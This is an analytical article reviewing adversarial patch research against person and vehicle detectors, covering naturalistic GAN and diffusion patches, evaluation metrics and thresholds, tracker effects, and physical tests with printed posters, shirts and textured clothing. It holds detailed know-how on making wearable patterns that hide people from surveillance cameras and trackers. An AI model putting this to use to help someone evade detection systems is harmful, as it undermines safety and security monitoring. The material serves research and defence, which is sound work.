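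Hu and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. Detectors learn from huge numbers of photographs to ignore most natural variation, so a natural-looking patch is closer to what they already ignore. The small search space is probably another reason for the trade-off. When Guesmi and colleagues tested a GAN-based patch on YOLOv3-tiny, raising τ from 1 to 100 lowered AP from 23.43 to 13.21, but the patch began to look unrealistic.

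A small search space also makes it harder to find a patch that works in many views. Hu and colleagues tested patches under six kinds of change at once, including rotation, creases and blur. Optimising a patch over those changes, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), lowered AP only from 63.37 to 60.44.

Guesmi and colleagues therefore optimised the pixels directly, without a generator, and added a loss term that rewards similarity to a chosen picture, such as a dog. The resulting patch lowered YOLOv3-tiny's AP to 6.54. When they removed the similarity term, the patch became a noisy pattern and AP fell to 2.54, so in this one case resembling a picture weakened the attack by 4 points of AP.

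Guesmi and colleagues also report that simulated creases raised AP from 10.02 to 69.20 for Hu and colleagues' patch, but only from 6.54 to 15.44 for their own. The comparison favours their method because they had optimised their patch with creases and Hu and colleagues had not. When Guesmi and colleagues optimised a GAN-based patch with creases, rotation and noise, its AP was 21.53 with the loose limit on τ, much closer to the result for their own patch.

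### From GANs to diffusion models

Diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, usually produce better images than GANs. *Diffusion to Confusion* describes the first use of a diffusion model to make naturalistic patches for detectors. The method generates an initial patch from a text prompt such as "dog". In each round, it adds noise to the patch, up to about the halfway level, removes the noise in a few steps guided by the same prompt, and tests the result on the detector. It then uses the detector's gradient to update the patch.

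Too little noise gave results that looked like those of the GAN method, while too much made the gradient vanish and stalled the optimisation. The prompt seems to keep the patch looking natural while barely weakening the attack. On YOLOv4-tiny, AP was 8.45 with the prompt "dog" and 8.21 when the team dropped the prompt after the first picture, but the patch then lost its natural look.

The table compares naturalistic patches with Thys and colleagues' unrestricted patch on INRIA. Each naturalistic patch was made for the detector in its row, but Thys and colleagues made theirs for YOLOv2 only. A lower AP means a stronger attack, and every detector would score 100 without a patch.

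| Detector | Thys and colleagues | Hu and colleagues (GAN) | *Diffusion to Confusion* | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 72.66 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 74.17 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.74 | 10.02 | 8.31 | 67.52 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 66.52 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 3.25 | 8.67 | 8.45 | 64.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 42.47 | 37.81 | 61.54 |

The unrestricted patch beats the GAN patches on all six detectors, even though on five of them only the GAN patch was made for that detector. The diffusion patches do slightly better than the unrestricted patch on YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN. All the naturalistic patches are far stronger than a grey square, and they differ from the unrestricted patch by at most about 12 points.

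An independent benchmark, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger gap. It used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches for 11 detectors, and pasted them onto images from INRIA and COCO. Without any defence, AP for people was 33.89 with Thys and colleagues' method and 36.57 with T-SEA, but 73.48 with the GAN method and 71.23 with the diffusion method.

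The benchmark figures are probably a better guide to what these methods achieve when other people use them. *Diffusion to Confusion* notes that earlier naturalistic methods need a lot of careful tuning, and its comparison uses the best results available for each method. The benchmark also includes COCO, where people appear in more varied ways. The benchmark's figures for the two naturalistic methods are about as high as those for the grey squares in the INRIA tests. This suggests the patches had a small effect, but the settings differ, so it doesn't prove that they only covered the body. Their main advantage in the benchmark was that most defences did little against them.

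It is also hard to say how natural these patches look. In Hu and colleagues' surveys of 24 people each, 62.5% to 75% of participants called each of the team's own examples natural, compared with 50% for a patch by Wu and colleagues and 8.3% for one by Thys and colleagues. *Diffusion to Confusion* surveyed 114 people after showing them examples of what counted as natural. Of their votes on Hu and colleagues' patches, 14.03% were positive, compared with 69.29% for the diffusion patches and 99.99% for real images. What people call natural depends on the instructions and on the other pictures in the survey. Participants also judged the patches as pictures, so the surveys didn't test whether people would notice one on a passer-by's shirt.

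### Recent work on the trade-off

Later diffusion methods differ mainly in what they optimise. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes some that adjust the latent image directly, one that adjusts its frequency components, and one that changes only a masked part so that the user can choose the style. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) reports more natural patches with competitive attack strength. Yan and colleagues' 2026 attack includes a loss term for blending the patch into clothing, but they still list limited naturalness as a weakness and suggest disguising patches as common patterns.

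Making a patch look natural may weaken it most when the attacker does not know the model. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) attacked systems that match images of the same person. With white-box access, an unrestricted patch cut mean AP from 90% to 0.4%, and a naturalistic one cut it to 5%. The naturalistic patch did far worse on unknown models. The paper attributes this to the restriction, which leaves less room for features that transfer. Re-identification is a different task from detection, so this is only indirect evidence about hiding people from detectors.

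Patches can be easier to disguise on vehicles than on people, because a stain on a lorry looks ordinary, while a patch worn by a person has to pass as clothing. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacked detectors that combine visible and infrared images, using patches for vehicles seen from drones. Patches that looked like rust, dried mud or urban camouflage all had high success rates while resembling the surface around them.

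Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, use camouflage clothing for this reason. They build the pattern from small tiles in a fixed set of colours, and optimise the shapes within each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. Extra loss terms make neighbouring tiles join smoothly and prevent the optimiser from using only a few tiles. They render the shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person from many angles, in different light and against different backgrounds.

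In digital tests, the camouflage clothing had an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. The earlier methods in the comparison all scored lower, and Thys and colleagues' patch reached only 12.6%. Much of that difference is probably because a pattern over the whole outfit stays visible when the person turns round, unlike a patch on the chest. Covering more of the body can therefore make up for the strength lost by looking natural, as long as camouflage clothing is inconspicuous in the wearer's surroundings.

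## How do we know that the pattern causes the miss?

An adversarial patch covers part of the person carrying it, and a detector may miss someone holding up even a blank sheet of card. Researchers therefore have to compare an optimised patch with a plain one of the same size. Even then, the success rate they measure depends on the detector's settings and, in a video, on how the missed frames are grouped.

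### Plain patches as a control

Wu and colleagues pasted several unoptimised patches onto people in COCO images. One was grey and one had random colours. A third was a crop from a painting by Georges Seurat of people with umbrellas in a park, which looks rather like the patch they had optimised against YOLOv2. They also tried the single colour that did YOLOv2 the most harm. The average precision (AP) for people was:

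| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Random colours | 52.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Most harmful single colour | 48.5 | 64.8 | 46.5 |
| Grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 47.9 |
| Optimised against that detector | 10.7 | 17.8 | 24.5 |

On YOLOv2, the optimised patch lowers AP by 52.9 points and the grey patch lowers it by 15.6, so covering the body explains roughly 30% of the drop. On this version of Faster R-CNN, the optimised patch lowers AP by 54.2 points, from 78.7 to 24.5, and the grey patch lowers it by 32.8, about 60% as much. Attributing that whole 54.2-point drop to the pattern would overestimate its effect by a factor of about 2.5.

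The split is rough, because how much covering the body lowers AP depends on the control. Random colours left AP between 4 and 7 points higher than grey did. The effect of covering also depends on the object. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, a grey patch cut AP for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 3.0. A patch optimised to hide people cut it to 2.0, which is little evidence that the pattern affects aeroplanes. For televisions, grey only reduced AP from 75.4 to 61.8, while the optimised patch reduced it to 12.4.

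In a test with printed posters, Wu and colleagues also held the YOLOv2 patch upside down, and it performed poorly. An upside-down patch covers the same area with the same colours and shapes, so it should work equally well if the detector is simply bad at coping with busy textures. The researchers conclude that the pattern exploits something specific that the detector has learned. The control supports this well, though it doesn't identify what that is. The upright pattern contains shapes like people and umbrellas, which are inverted when the poster is turned over. But the Seurat crop also has such shapes the right way up, and it was only slightly stronger than grey on YOLOv2.

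### Counting only the people whom a grey patch leaves visible

Comparing two AP figures doesn't show which people the pattern hid. Liang and colleagues therefore test the same images under both patches and calculate the conditional attack success rate (cASR):

cASR = (images where the model finds the person under grey but not under the adversarial patch) / (images where it finds the person under grey)

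Suppose there are 100 images with one person in each. The detector finds the person in 90 of them without a patch and in 80 of those 90 under a grey patch. Under the adversarial patch, it finds the person in 30 of those 80 and in none of the other 10. There are three ways to state the result:

| Measure | Calculation | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attack success rate (ASR) | 60 / 90 = 66.7% | How often does carrying this patch hide a person whom the detector would otherwise find? |
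| Raw ASR minus the grey failures | 60 / 90 − 10 / 90 = 55.6% | How much more often does it do so than a grey patch? |
| cASR | 50 / 80 = 62.5% | When a grey patch isn't enough to hide the person, how often is the pattern enough? |

The first figure matters most to someone running a camera, for whom the reason a person went undetected is unimportant. The other two are meant to isolate the pattern's effect. Subtraction can understate that effect, because the 10 people whom grey had already hidden stay in the denominator even though the pattern could not have changed the result for them. If grey hid 80 of the 90 people and the adversarial patch hid all 90, subtraction would give 11.1%, even though the pattern hid everyone whom grey had not. The cASR would be 100%.

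However, that 100% would rest on only 10 images, and cASR always rests on a small share of the images when the grey patch causes many misses. The remaining images also differ from model to model, and they tend to show the people who are easiest to detect. In one set of 999 street images, as few as 305 counted for one model. Liang and colleagues point out that the grey patch causes the most misses in models that draw tight boxes, because covering the middle of the body makes those boxes fit too badly to count. Raw ASR would penalise these models for drawing tight boxes.

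### When a badly placed box counts as a miss

Under all of these measures, a person normally counts as missed if no reported box overlaps them with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, so a detector can miss a person and still report a box. Liang and colleagues therefore separate omissions, where there is no box at all, from substitutions, where the box is on the patch, and displacements, where it is on neither the person nor the patch, though it may still cover part of the person. When they raised the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the cASR for one vision-language model rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. In every counted success, the model still reported a box, but in the wrong place or of the wrong size, so the attack never hid the person.

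Fragmented boxes cause a similar problem. A patch can make the detector report one box on the head and shoulders and another on the legs. If neither reaches an IoU of 0.5, the person counts as missed and both boxes count as false alarms, which lowers both recall and precision. Wu and colleagues saw this with printed clothing, where AP fell more sharply than the success rate because the detector often drew several partial boxes on one person. They counted an attack as a full success only if the person had no box, and as a partial success if a box covered less than half of the person.

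Cao and colleagues use a stricter measure, a success rate by image that they call the practical attack success rate (PASR). Under this measure, a person counts as hidden only if no reported box touches them. One of their patches hid 92.09% of people from a small version of YOLOv3 by the usual definition, but in about a quarter of the images, every person still had at least one box touching them.

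PASR is more lenient than ordinary ASR in one respect, because an image counts as a success if the patch hides just one person. A patch that hides one person out of five therefore scores 100% on that image under PASR but 20% under ASR. This probably explains why an earlier attack on YOLOv5 scores higher on PASR (40.77%) than on ASR (35.88%) in the reported results. In a crowd, however, PASR can understate a patch's success, because a box that correctly surrounds one person may touch a neighbour whom the patch has hidden.

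AP also has more than one definition. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* averages it over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, so a loosely fitting box lowers the score even when it is on the right person. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a paper on radar images, one detector with no patch has a mean AP (mAP) of 96.7 at an IoU limit of 0.5 but 69.1 when averaged over that range.

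### Can an operator recover the object by lowering the threshold?

An attack's success rate applies to one confidence threshold, and an operator who suspects an attack could lower the threshold. Whether this would help depends on how far the patch has reduced the detector's scores for the object and how many false alarms the lower threshold would add.

Suppose a detector gives four people scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and a patch lowers these to 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector now misses all four, so the patch's success rate is 100%. If the only false alarms score 0.10, AP is still perfect, because every person outranks every false alarm. The operator can lower the threshold to 0.2 and detect all four people without any false alarms. Now suppose there are four false alarms at 0.45 instead. The first person ranks fifth, at a precision of 1/5, and the others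 follow at 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, so AP averages out to about 0.37. A threshold of 0.2 still detects everyone, but half of the reported boxes are false.

AP is therefore closer to the operator's question than ASR, since it falls when the patch pushes people's scores below those of false alarms. But it can make a strong attack look weak. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised the outline of a heat-blocking sheet to hide people from infrared detectors. YOLOv3's confidence fell by 0.72 on average, while AP fell only from 1.00 to 0.91. They had selected about 120 people whom the detector found with the highest confidence, so there were probably few false alarms to outrank them once the attack lowered their scores. On Faster R-CNN, AP fell to 0.21.

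Yong and colleagues add that many papers calculate AP only from boxes that score above a cutoff such as 0.5. The resulting AP depends on that cutoff. A person whose box scores 0.45 counts as missed, which makes the drop in AP look larger.

Lee and Kolter avoided relying on one cutoff by reporting mAP at three. For their clipped patch, the results were:

| Threshold | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Share remaining |
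|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 7.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 10.4 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 13.8 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.001 almost doubles mAP with the patch, but the detector still loses three quarters of its performance, so an operator could not have undone this attack by changing the threshold. The figures don't show whether the objects' boxes had scores close to zero or were outranked by false alarms, as in the second version of the example.

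No real system could run at a threshold of 0.001, because it would produce too many false alarms. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 1,000 contains a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, a guard gets 90 false alarms an hour. If lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the rate to one frame in 20, the guard gets 4,500. Many of these would be the same object, such as a lamp post, detected in successive frames, so there would be fewer separate incidents. But far lower rates would be dangerous in a car that brakes for false alarms.

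Newer tests give mixed answers. Liang and colleagues varied the threshold for several recent detectors, each attacked with its own patch. Grounding DINO, the last in this table, finds objects that match a text prompt:

| Detector | Usual threshold | cASR at usual threshold | cASR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.5 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 0.5 | 61.9% | 34.7% |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 0.3 | 63.6% | 4.5% |

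A lower threshold almost cancels the attack on Grounding DINO but does little for YOLO11s, where the patch has evidently pushed most scores below 0.1. However, these figures don't account for the false detections that a lower threshold can add, because the test accepts any box that fits the person and does not penalise the others. A detector that covered the picture with boxes would do very well.

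The success of the infrared attacks also depends on the threshold. Yong and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack that succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% of the time at 0.6. Their own method was more robust in digital tests but less so with a real sheet. In a recording of a person carrying the sheet while walking from 45 to 35 metres away, YOLOv3 missed them in every frame at a threshold of 0.5, in 92% of frames at 0.3 and in 10% at 0.1. Between 25 and 15 metres, it missed them in 31%, 16% and 4% of frames at the same three thresholds.

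An operator needs the miss rate and the number of false alarms at each threshold. The radar study comes closest because it reports both, but not over a range of thresholds. Its patch made the detector miss 41.3% of targets and produce about one false alarm per image.

The attacker's loss probably affects the answer as well. The hinge loss that Wu and colleagues use stops penalising a box once its raw score falls below −1, a probability of about 0.27, so a threshold of 0.2 might recover people whom a threshold of 0.3 misses. A loss that keeps lowering the highest score has no such cutoff.

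Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average scores. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for detectors that find cars in aerial images, uses the average confidence over all real objects as its main measure. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses the relative fall in objectness, and adds mAP to check that lower scores lead to missed vehicles. The check is necessary because some vehicles can score above the threshold even when the average is low.

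### Missed frames and missed people

In video, software usually links detections across frames into tracks. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common design. The tracker uses each object's recent position and speed to predict where it will be in the next frame, then matches that prediction to the new box that overlaps it best. If no box matches, the tracker continues the track from the prediction alone. With commonly recommended settings and 30 frames a second, it deletes a track after 60 frames without a match and starts a new one only after six frames of steady detection.

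To remove a person who already has a track, a hiding attack must therefore work for two seconds, or 60 frames, without a break. If each frame were an independent trial, a patch that hides the person in 90% of frames would have about a 0.2% chance (0.9^60) of hiding them in all 60. At 98% per frame, the chance would be only 30%. Jia and colleagues conclude that even 98% is not enough, and that no attack they knew of reached that rate.

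Frames are not independent, though. A person hardly moves in a thirtieth of a second, so the distance, the light, the angle of the patch and the folds in the cloth stay almost the same. A detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. This makes long runs of misses much more likely than calculated, and long runs of detections more likely too.

The success rate per frame is therefore a poor predictor of whether the track survives. Suppose a patch hides someone in 75 frames out of 100. If the detector finds the person in every fourth frame, the longest gap is three frames, or a tenth of a second, and the track survives easily. If the 75 missed frames are consecutive, the gap lasts two and a half seconds and the tracker deletes the track.

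The same dependence weakens the evidence from a single recording. Three hundred frames of one person walking towards a camera are closer to one trial than to 300, and a second walk on a cloudier day might give a different figure. The reliability of a result depends more on the number of people, places and walks than on the number of frames.

This is why the loss in *AdvSerial* rewards long runs of misses. How long a run must be to break a track depends on the tracker. If a patch hid someone for 20 frames in a row, a tracker with a memory of 60 frames would resume the track afterwards, at least if the person kept moving in the predicted direction. A tracker that deletes a track after five frames, which Jia and colleagues also tested, would lose the person.

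Trackers help less if the patch is working when the person first comes into view, because there is no track to continue and starting a new one requires detections in six consecutive frames. If the detector finds the person in half of the frames and the misses are scattered at random, the chance that any particular six frames all contain a detection is 0.5 to the power of 6, or 1.6%. The six-frame rule is meant to filter out brief false alarms, but it also removes brief detections of a real person. An alarm triggered by any single detection would catch the person sooner but go off by mistake more often.

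An attacker can also exploit the tracker itself. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that removes an object's box and puts a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and calculates that the object is moving away. By the time the detector recovers, the track has moved in the wrong direction, and the tracker takes six frames to start a new one for the real object. In 20 driving clips, this worked nearly every time with three attacked frames, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks that only hid the object. They altered the clips digitally and used patterns computed for particular frames, which isn't possible with a printed patch. Still, the result shows that an attack that causes very few missed frames can do more harm to a tracking system than one that causes many.

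### How results depend on the scene

A patch's success rate on a video is an average over the views the camera happened to record. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, argue that researchers should instead map the conditions in which a fixed patch works, which they call its operational envelope. They build a 3D model of a real scene from photographs taken from many positions, attach the patch to an object in the model, and render the result from new viewpoints.

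They checked the method by printing patches, attaching them to seven objects such as a stop sign and a laptop, and taking about 300 photographs of each. They then compared the success rate in the photographs with the rate in matching views of the model, and with the common shortcut of reshaping a flat patch and pasting it into the picture. Some of the results were:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Patch in the 3D model | Pasted patch |
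|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| All views | All angles | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The overall figure for pasted patches is only 6 points too high, but at steep angles they appeared to work 60% of the time, while the printed patch almost never worked. The 3D model also matches the photographs more closely overall than it does in individual results. At 3 metres or more, the model's rate is about 17 points too high for views within 15°, and smaller errors in the other direction partly cancel this out. Yuan and Zhang accept that the model is less reliable at a distance and rely mainly on nearer views.

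The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of views. Based on these figures, the printed patch would have a success rate of about 56% if 90% of the close-up photographs were taken from the front and 10% from a steep angle, and about 6% if the proportions were reversed.

The comparison with photographs used an image classifier and patches designed to produce a particular wrong label, so it doesn't directly validate the method for hiding attacks. Yuan and Zhang then tested hiding attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in models of 59 scenes centred on one object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene. The patches worked best near the view they had been optimised for and weakened as the camera moved away, more quickly in the driving scenes. In those scenes, the loss often depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a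 roadside sign on one side only, and moving the camera one way makes the sign more oblique while moving it the other way does not. The two detectors also failed in different views of the same scene, so testing from one position could give the wrong ranking.

For hiding attacks, the reported "attack gain" is the miss rate with the patch minus the miss rate in the same view without it. This removes the misses that distance or a bad angle would have caused anyway. But the comparison is with an uncovered object, not one covered by a grey patch, and the standard patch covered 20% of the target. Some of the gain may therefore come from covering part of the sign rather than from the pattern, and the published results don't show how much.

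## What survives printing, wearing and filming?

A patch usually works less well once someone prints it and wears it in front of a camera. The printer changes the colours, the cloth folds as the wearer moves, and the camera processes the picture before the detector receives it. Physical tests measure how much of the effect remains, but they take a lot of work and tend to cover few people and places.

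### Posters and sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues printed ten patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. They took four photographs of each poster at each location, from two distances and with the poster held at two heights. Including control shots in which nobody held a poster, they took 630 photographs.

The optimised posters hid people more often than a white poster or the Seurat painting. Patches that did well in digital tests generally did well as posters too, though they were weaker in print. Random changes of view during optimisation helped less than one might expect. The YOLOv2 patch made with these changes beat the one made without them on average precision (AP), but their success rates were closer.

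The team then printed eight designs on shirts and photographed a person wearing each one at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. This gave 40 photographs for each shirt and 360 in total, including controls. Sweatshirts with patterns optimised against YOLOv2 hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about 50% of the time, but they worked poorly against other detectors.

That 50% is a rough figure, because even if the 40 photographs were independent, chance alone could put the result anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The real uncertainty is larger, because photographs of one person at ten places are not fully independent.

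Results with posters also did not reliably predict results with shirts. FCOS, a detector without preset anchor boxes, was the easiest to fool with posters, even though the team had not optimised any patch against it. But it coped well with the shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training pictures than a poster does.

### What the camera removes

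Wu and colleagues considered three reasons why printed patches are weaker than digital ones. The camera's processing and image compression may change the pattern slightly. Software that pastes a patch into a photograph may leave artefacts along the patch's edges that help the attack, and a printed patch would lack them. A large print may also differ from the digital pattern in colour and texture.

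Wu and colleagues tested this with what they call paper dolls. They printed 20 photographs from the COCO dataset, laid small paper patches on the people in them, and photographed the result. The patches were flat and accurately printed, and nobody had to wear or hold them. If large prints were the main problem, the dolls should have worked almost as well as the digital patches, but they did only slightly better than the posters. The researchers conclude that most of the loss comes from the imaging process, meaning the camera's processing, the division of the scene into pixels, and compression.

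This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the first two explanations. A paper patch lying on a photograph has no software artefacts along its edges either, so their absence could account for some of the loss. Photographing a print of a digitally patched picture would help separate the two, because the print would still contain the artefacts.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence that the camera matters. The researchers varied the weight of the loss term that makes a pattern smooth. With a low weight, the pattern had sharp detail and hid people from YOLOv2 in 82% of digital frames, but in only 51% of frames when someone wore it on a shirt. A smoother pattern hid people in 74% of digital frames and 57% of frames when worn. Xu and colleagues think the camera didn't capture the sharp detail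 well.

Cameras also process images differently, so a pattern that works with one may fail with another. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that differences between cameras can strongly affect how stable an attack is.

### Folds in the cloth

Unlike a rigid poster, a shirt bends and creases when its wearer moves. Wu and colleagues tried to prepare a patch for this by applying random warps during optimisation. To their surprise, the resulting patch was weaker than the ordinary YOLOv2 patch on posters, and the warping did not help on shirts either. Xu and colleagues, however, found that the same kind of warp helped a great deal.

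Both teams used a thin plate spline, a formula for bending an image smoothly so that chosen control points land in chosen places. For a point at position (x, y), the horizontal shift is

Δ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

A second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The first three terms can move, stretch or slant the whole image. The sum adds the bends, where rᵢ is the distance from the point to control point i and cᵢ is the strength of that control point's influence. Solving a set of linear equations gives all the coefficients once the control points' positions before and after the warp are known.

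Xu and colleagues took those positions from real cloth. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and used software to find the corners of the squares in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames showed how the cloth had moved. They applied these measured warps to the pattern during optimisation. They also printed 960 colours on a shirt, filmed them, and fitted a formula that predicts how each digital colour will look on cloth. The formula replaced the usual penalty for colours that don't print well.

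They tested the finished shirts in 24 videos, with 928 frames in total, in which two or three people walked together and one wore the pattern. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded:

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without cloth warps | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
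| Xu and colleagues, with cloth warps | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The comparison is reasonably fair, because Xu and colleagues ran Thys and colleagues' code on the same training videos they used for the shirt and made all the patterns the same size, so covering more of the body cannot explain the differences. With people and places that were not in the training videos, the shirt still hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 59% of frames. It did worst outdoors, at 47%, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to changing light.

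The two teams most likely got opposite results because their warps came from different sources. Xu and colleagues used warps that a real T-shirt had made, while Wu and colleagues used random ones, which may have included many that cloth never makes. Optimising a patch for those extra warps would tend to weaken it on real folds. Wu and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of optimising with such warps, and consistent with that, their warped patch was also weaker in digital tests. The physical tests differed too, because a walking person's shirt moves more than the shirt of someone posing for a photograph. Neither team tried the other's warps on its own data, so the explanation based on the source of the warps is unconfirmed.

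The gain from modelling cloth also varied with the situation. With the camera one or two metres away, the warps raised the success rate from 27% to 53% for a crouching person, but only from 26% to 32% for someone sitting, whose posture hid much of the shirt. The rate rose from 69% to 73% in a busy office and from 51% to 54% at a crossroads, much smaller gains than the 20 points in the main test.

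Xu and colleagues' 57% and Wu and colleagues' 50% don't measure quite the same thing. Xu and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.7, at which both detectors still found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes. Wu and colleagues used a raw score of zero for YOLOv2, which would be a probability of 0.5 under the standard conversion. If so, the lower threshold made their detector harder to evade.

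### Turning away from the camera

Xu and colleagues' shirt worked well when the wearer was within about 20 degrees of facing the camera. Its success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern went out of view.

A patch worn on the chest looks much narrower from the side than from the front. As a simplified example, suppose the torso is a cylinder 100 cm around, with a patch 40 cm wide on the front. The patch covers 144 of the cylinder's 360 degrees, and a distant camera can see 180. From the front, the whole patch is visible and looks about 30 cm wide. From the side, only half of it is visible, at such a steep angle that it looks about 11 cm wide.

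At 30 degrees, the camera would still see more than 90% of the patch. An arm might cover some of it, but the lost area alone probably doesn't explain such a sharp drop. The patch seems to work only when most of its pattern is visible and its parts are in the right places.

Zhanhao Hu and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), they measured it by cutting patches out of larger patterns. Thys and colleagues' patch, whole and in its usual position, reduced YOLOv2's AP to 35.2. When Hu's team tiled that patch and cut out pieces at random, AP was 82.7. Most pieces contained parts of several copies, and the optimiser had only worked on the whole patch.

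Hu and colleagues looked for a texture in which any piece would fool a detector. They first trained a network that can generate a texture of any size. The network treats every position in the same way, so a piece from one part of the texture should be as effective as a piece from another. They then searched for a small input to the network that could be repeated indefinitely. They treated the input's left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom, so that the optimiser could also work on pieces that crossed a join.

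Random pieces of the finished texture reduced AP to 36.2, almost as low as with the whole patch by Thys and colleagues. The first stage alone gave an AP of 47.0. Optimising the pixels of a repeating tile directly, without the network, gave 66.4. A large pattern that did not repeat gave 85.5, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that large patterns are hard to optimise.

For the physical test, they had a tailor make clothes from printed polyester. Three people wore them and turned slowly in a full circle, two metres from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors. This gave 192 frames for each garment. YOLOv2's AP over the whole turn was:

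| Pattern on the clothes | AP |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 100.0 |
| Thys and colleagues, one patch | 99.5 |
| Thys and colleagues, repeated | 99.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, one patch | 100.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, repeated | 95.2 |
| Hu and colleagues' texture | 35.9 |

These figures understate the effect of the older patches, partly because AP can stay high even when detection scores fall. Hu and colleagues also averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. By this measure, the single patches worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. Repeating the patches gave some effect from every angle, though the success rate stayed below 50% at almost all of them. The new texture reached almost 100% from the front and back and was weaker from the side, where the camera sees less cloth.

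The comparison probably favours the new texture. Hu and colleagues copied the older patterns from the published papers, and Xu and colleagues had optimised theirs on their own videos, so that pattern may have suited the conditions in those videos better than the conditions in Hu's test. But the new texture's advantage is too large for this to explain fully.

Wu and colleagues found that repeating a patch over a whole shirt did not make it less effective, which seems to conflict with the weak results for random pieces. But they photographed the shirt only from the front and back, where a camera could often see at least one nearly complete copy, and not from the angles where repeated patches work worst.

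Clothes with more visible cloth worked much better. Averaged over the nine thresholds, a dress hid the wearer from YOLOv2 89.3% of the time, a T-shirt 77.1% and a skirt 28.7%, compared with 9.2% for clothes with random colours. Textures made for other detectors also worked, with average rates of 93.0% on Faster R-CNN and 70.1% on YOLOv3. For YOLOv3, the team first shrank the pictures to half their size, which may have made the attack easier. Shrinking alone did not cause the misses, because random colours hid almost nobody from YOLOv3 under the same conditions.

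Hu and colleagues also included random cloth warps when they optimised their pattern, and their results were strong. This suggests that such warps don't necessarily ruin a pattern, though random warps seem to have weakened Wu and colleagues' patch.

### Distance and light

As a person moves away, the patch covers fewer pixels. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the detector receives an image 416 pixels wide. At 3 metres, the image covers a width of about 3.5 metres, so a 40 cm patch is 48 pixels across. At 9 metres, it is only 16 pixels across. If the original pattern was 300 pixels wide, each image pixel then blends a block of about 19 by 19 pattern pixels, and finer detail disappears.

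Xu and colleagues' shirt worked well up to about 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The clothes with Hu and colleagues' texture also became less effective at a distance.

For their benchmark of defences, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Without a defence, AP rose from about 60% to 85% with distance, so the patches were much less effective from far away. They were also weaker in brighter light. They seem to have been most effective within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP with defences was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

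The general trends are credible, but 540 frames is not many for so many conditions. That averages 18 frames per patch, while three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before any change of angle. The effect of light is also hard to interpret without the detector's results at each light level for people with no patch. A detector may find people less reliably in dim light anyway, which would make the patch seem stronger than it is.

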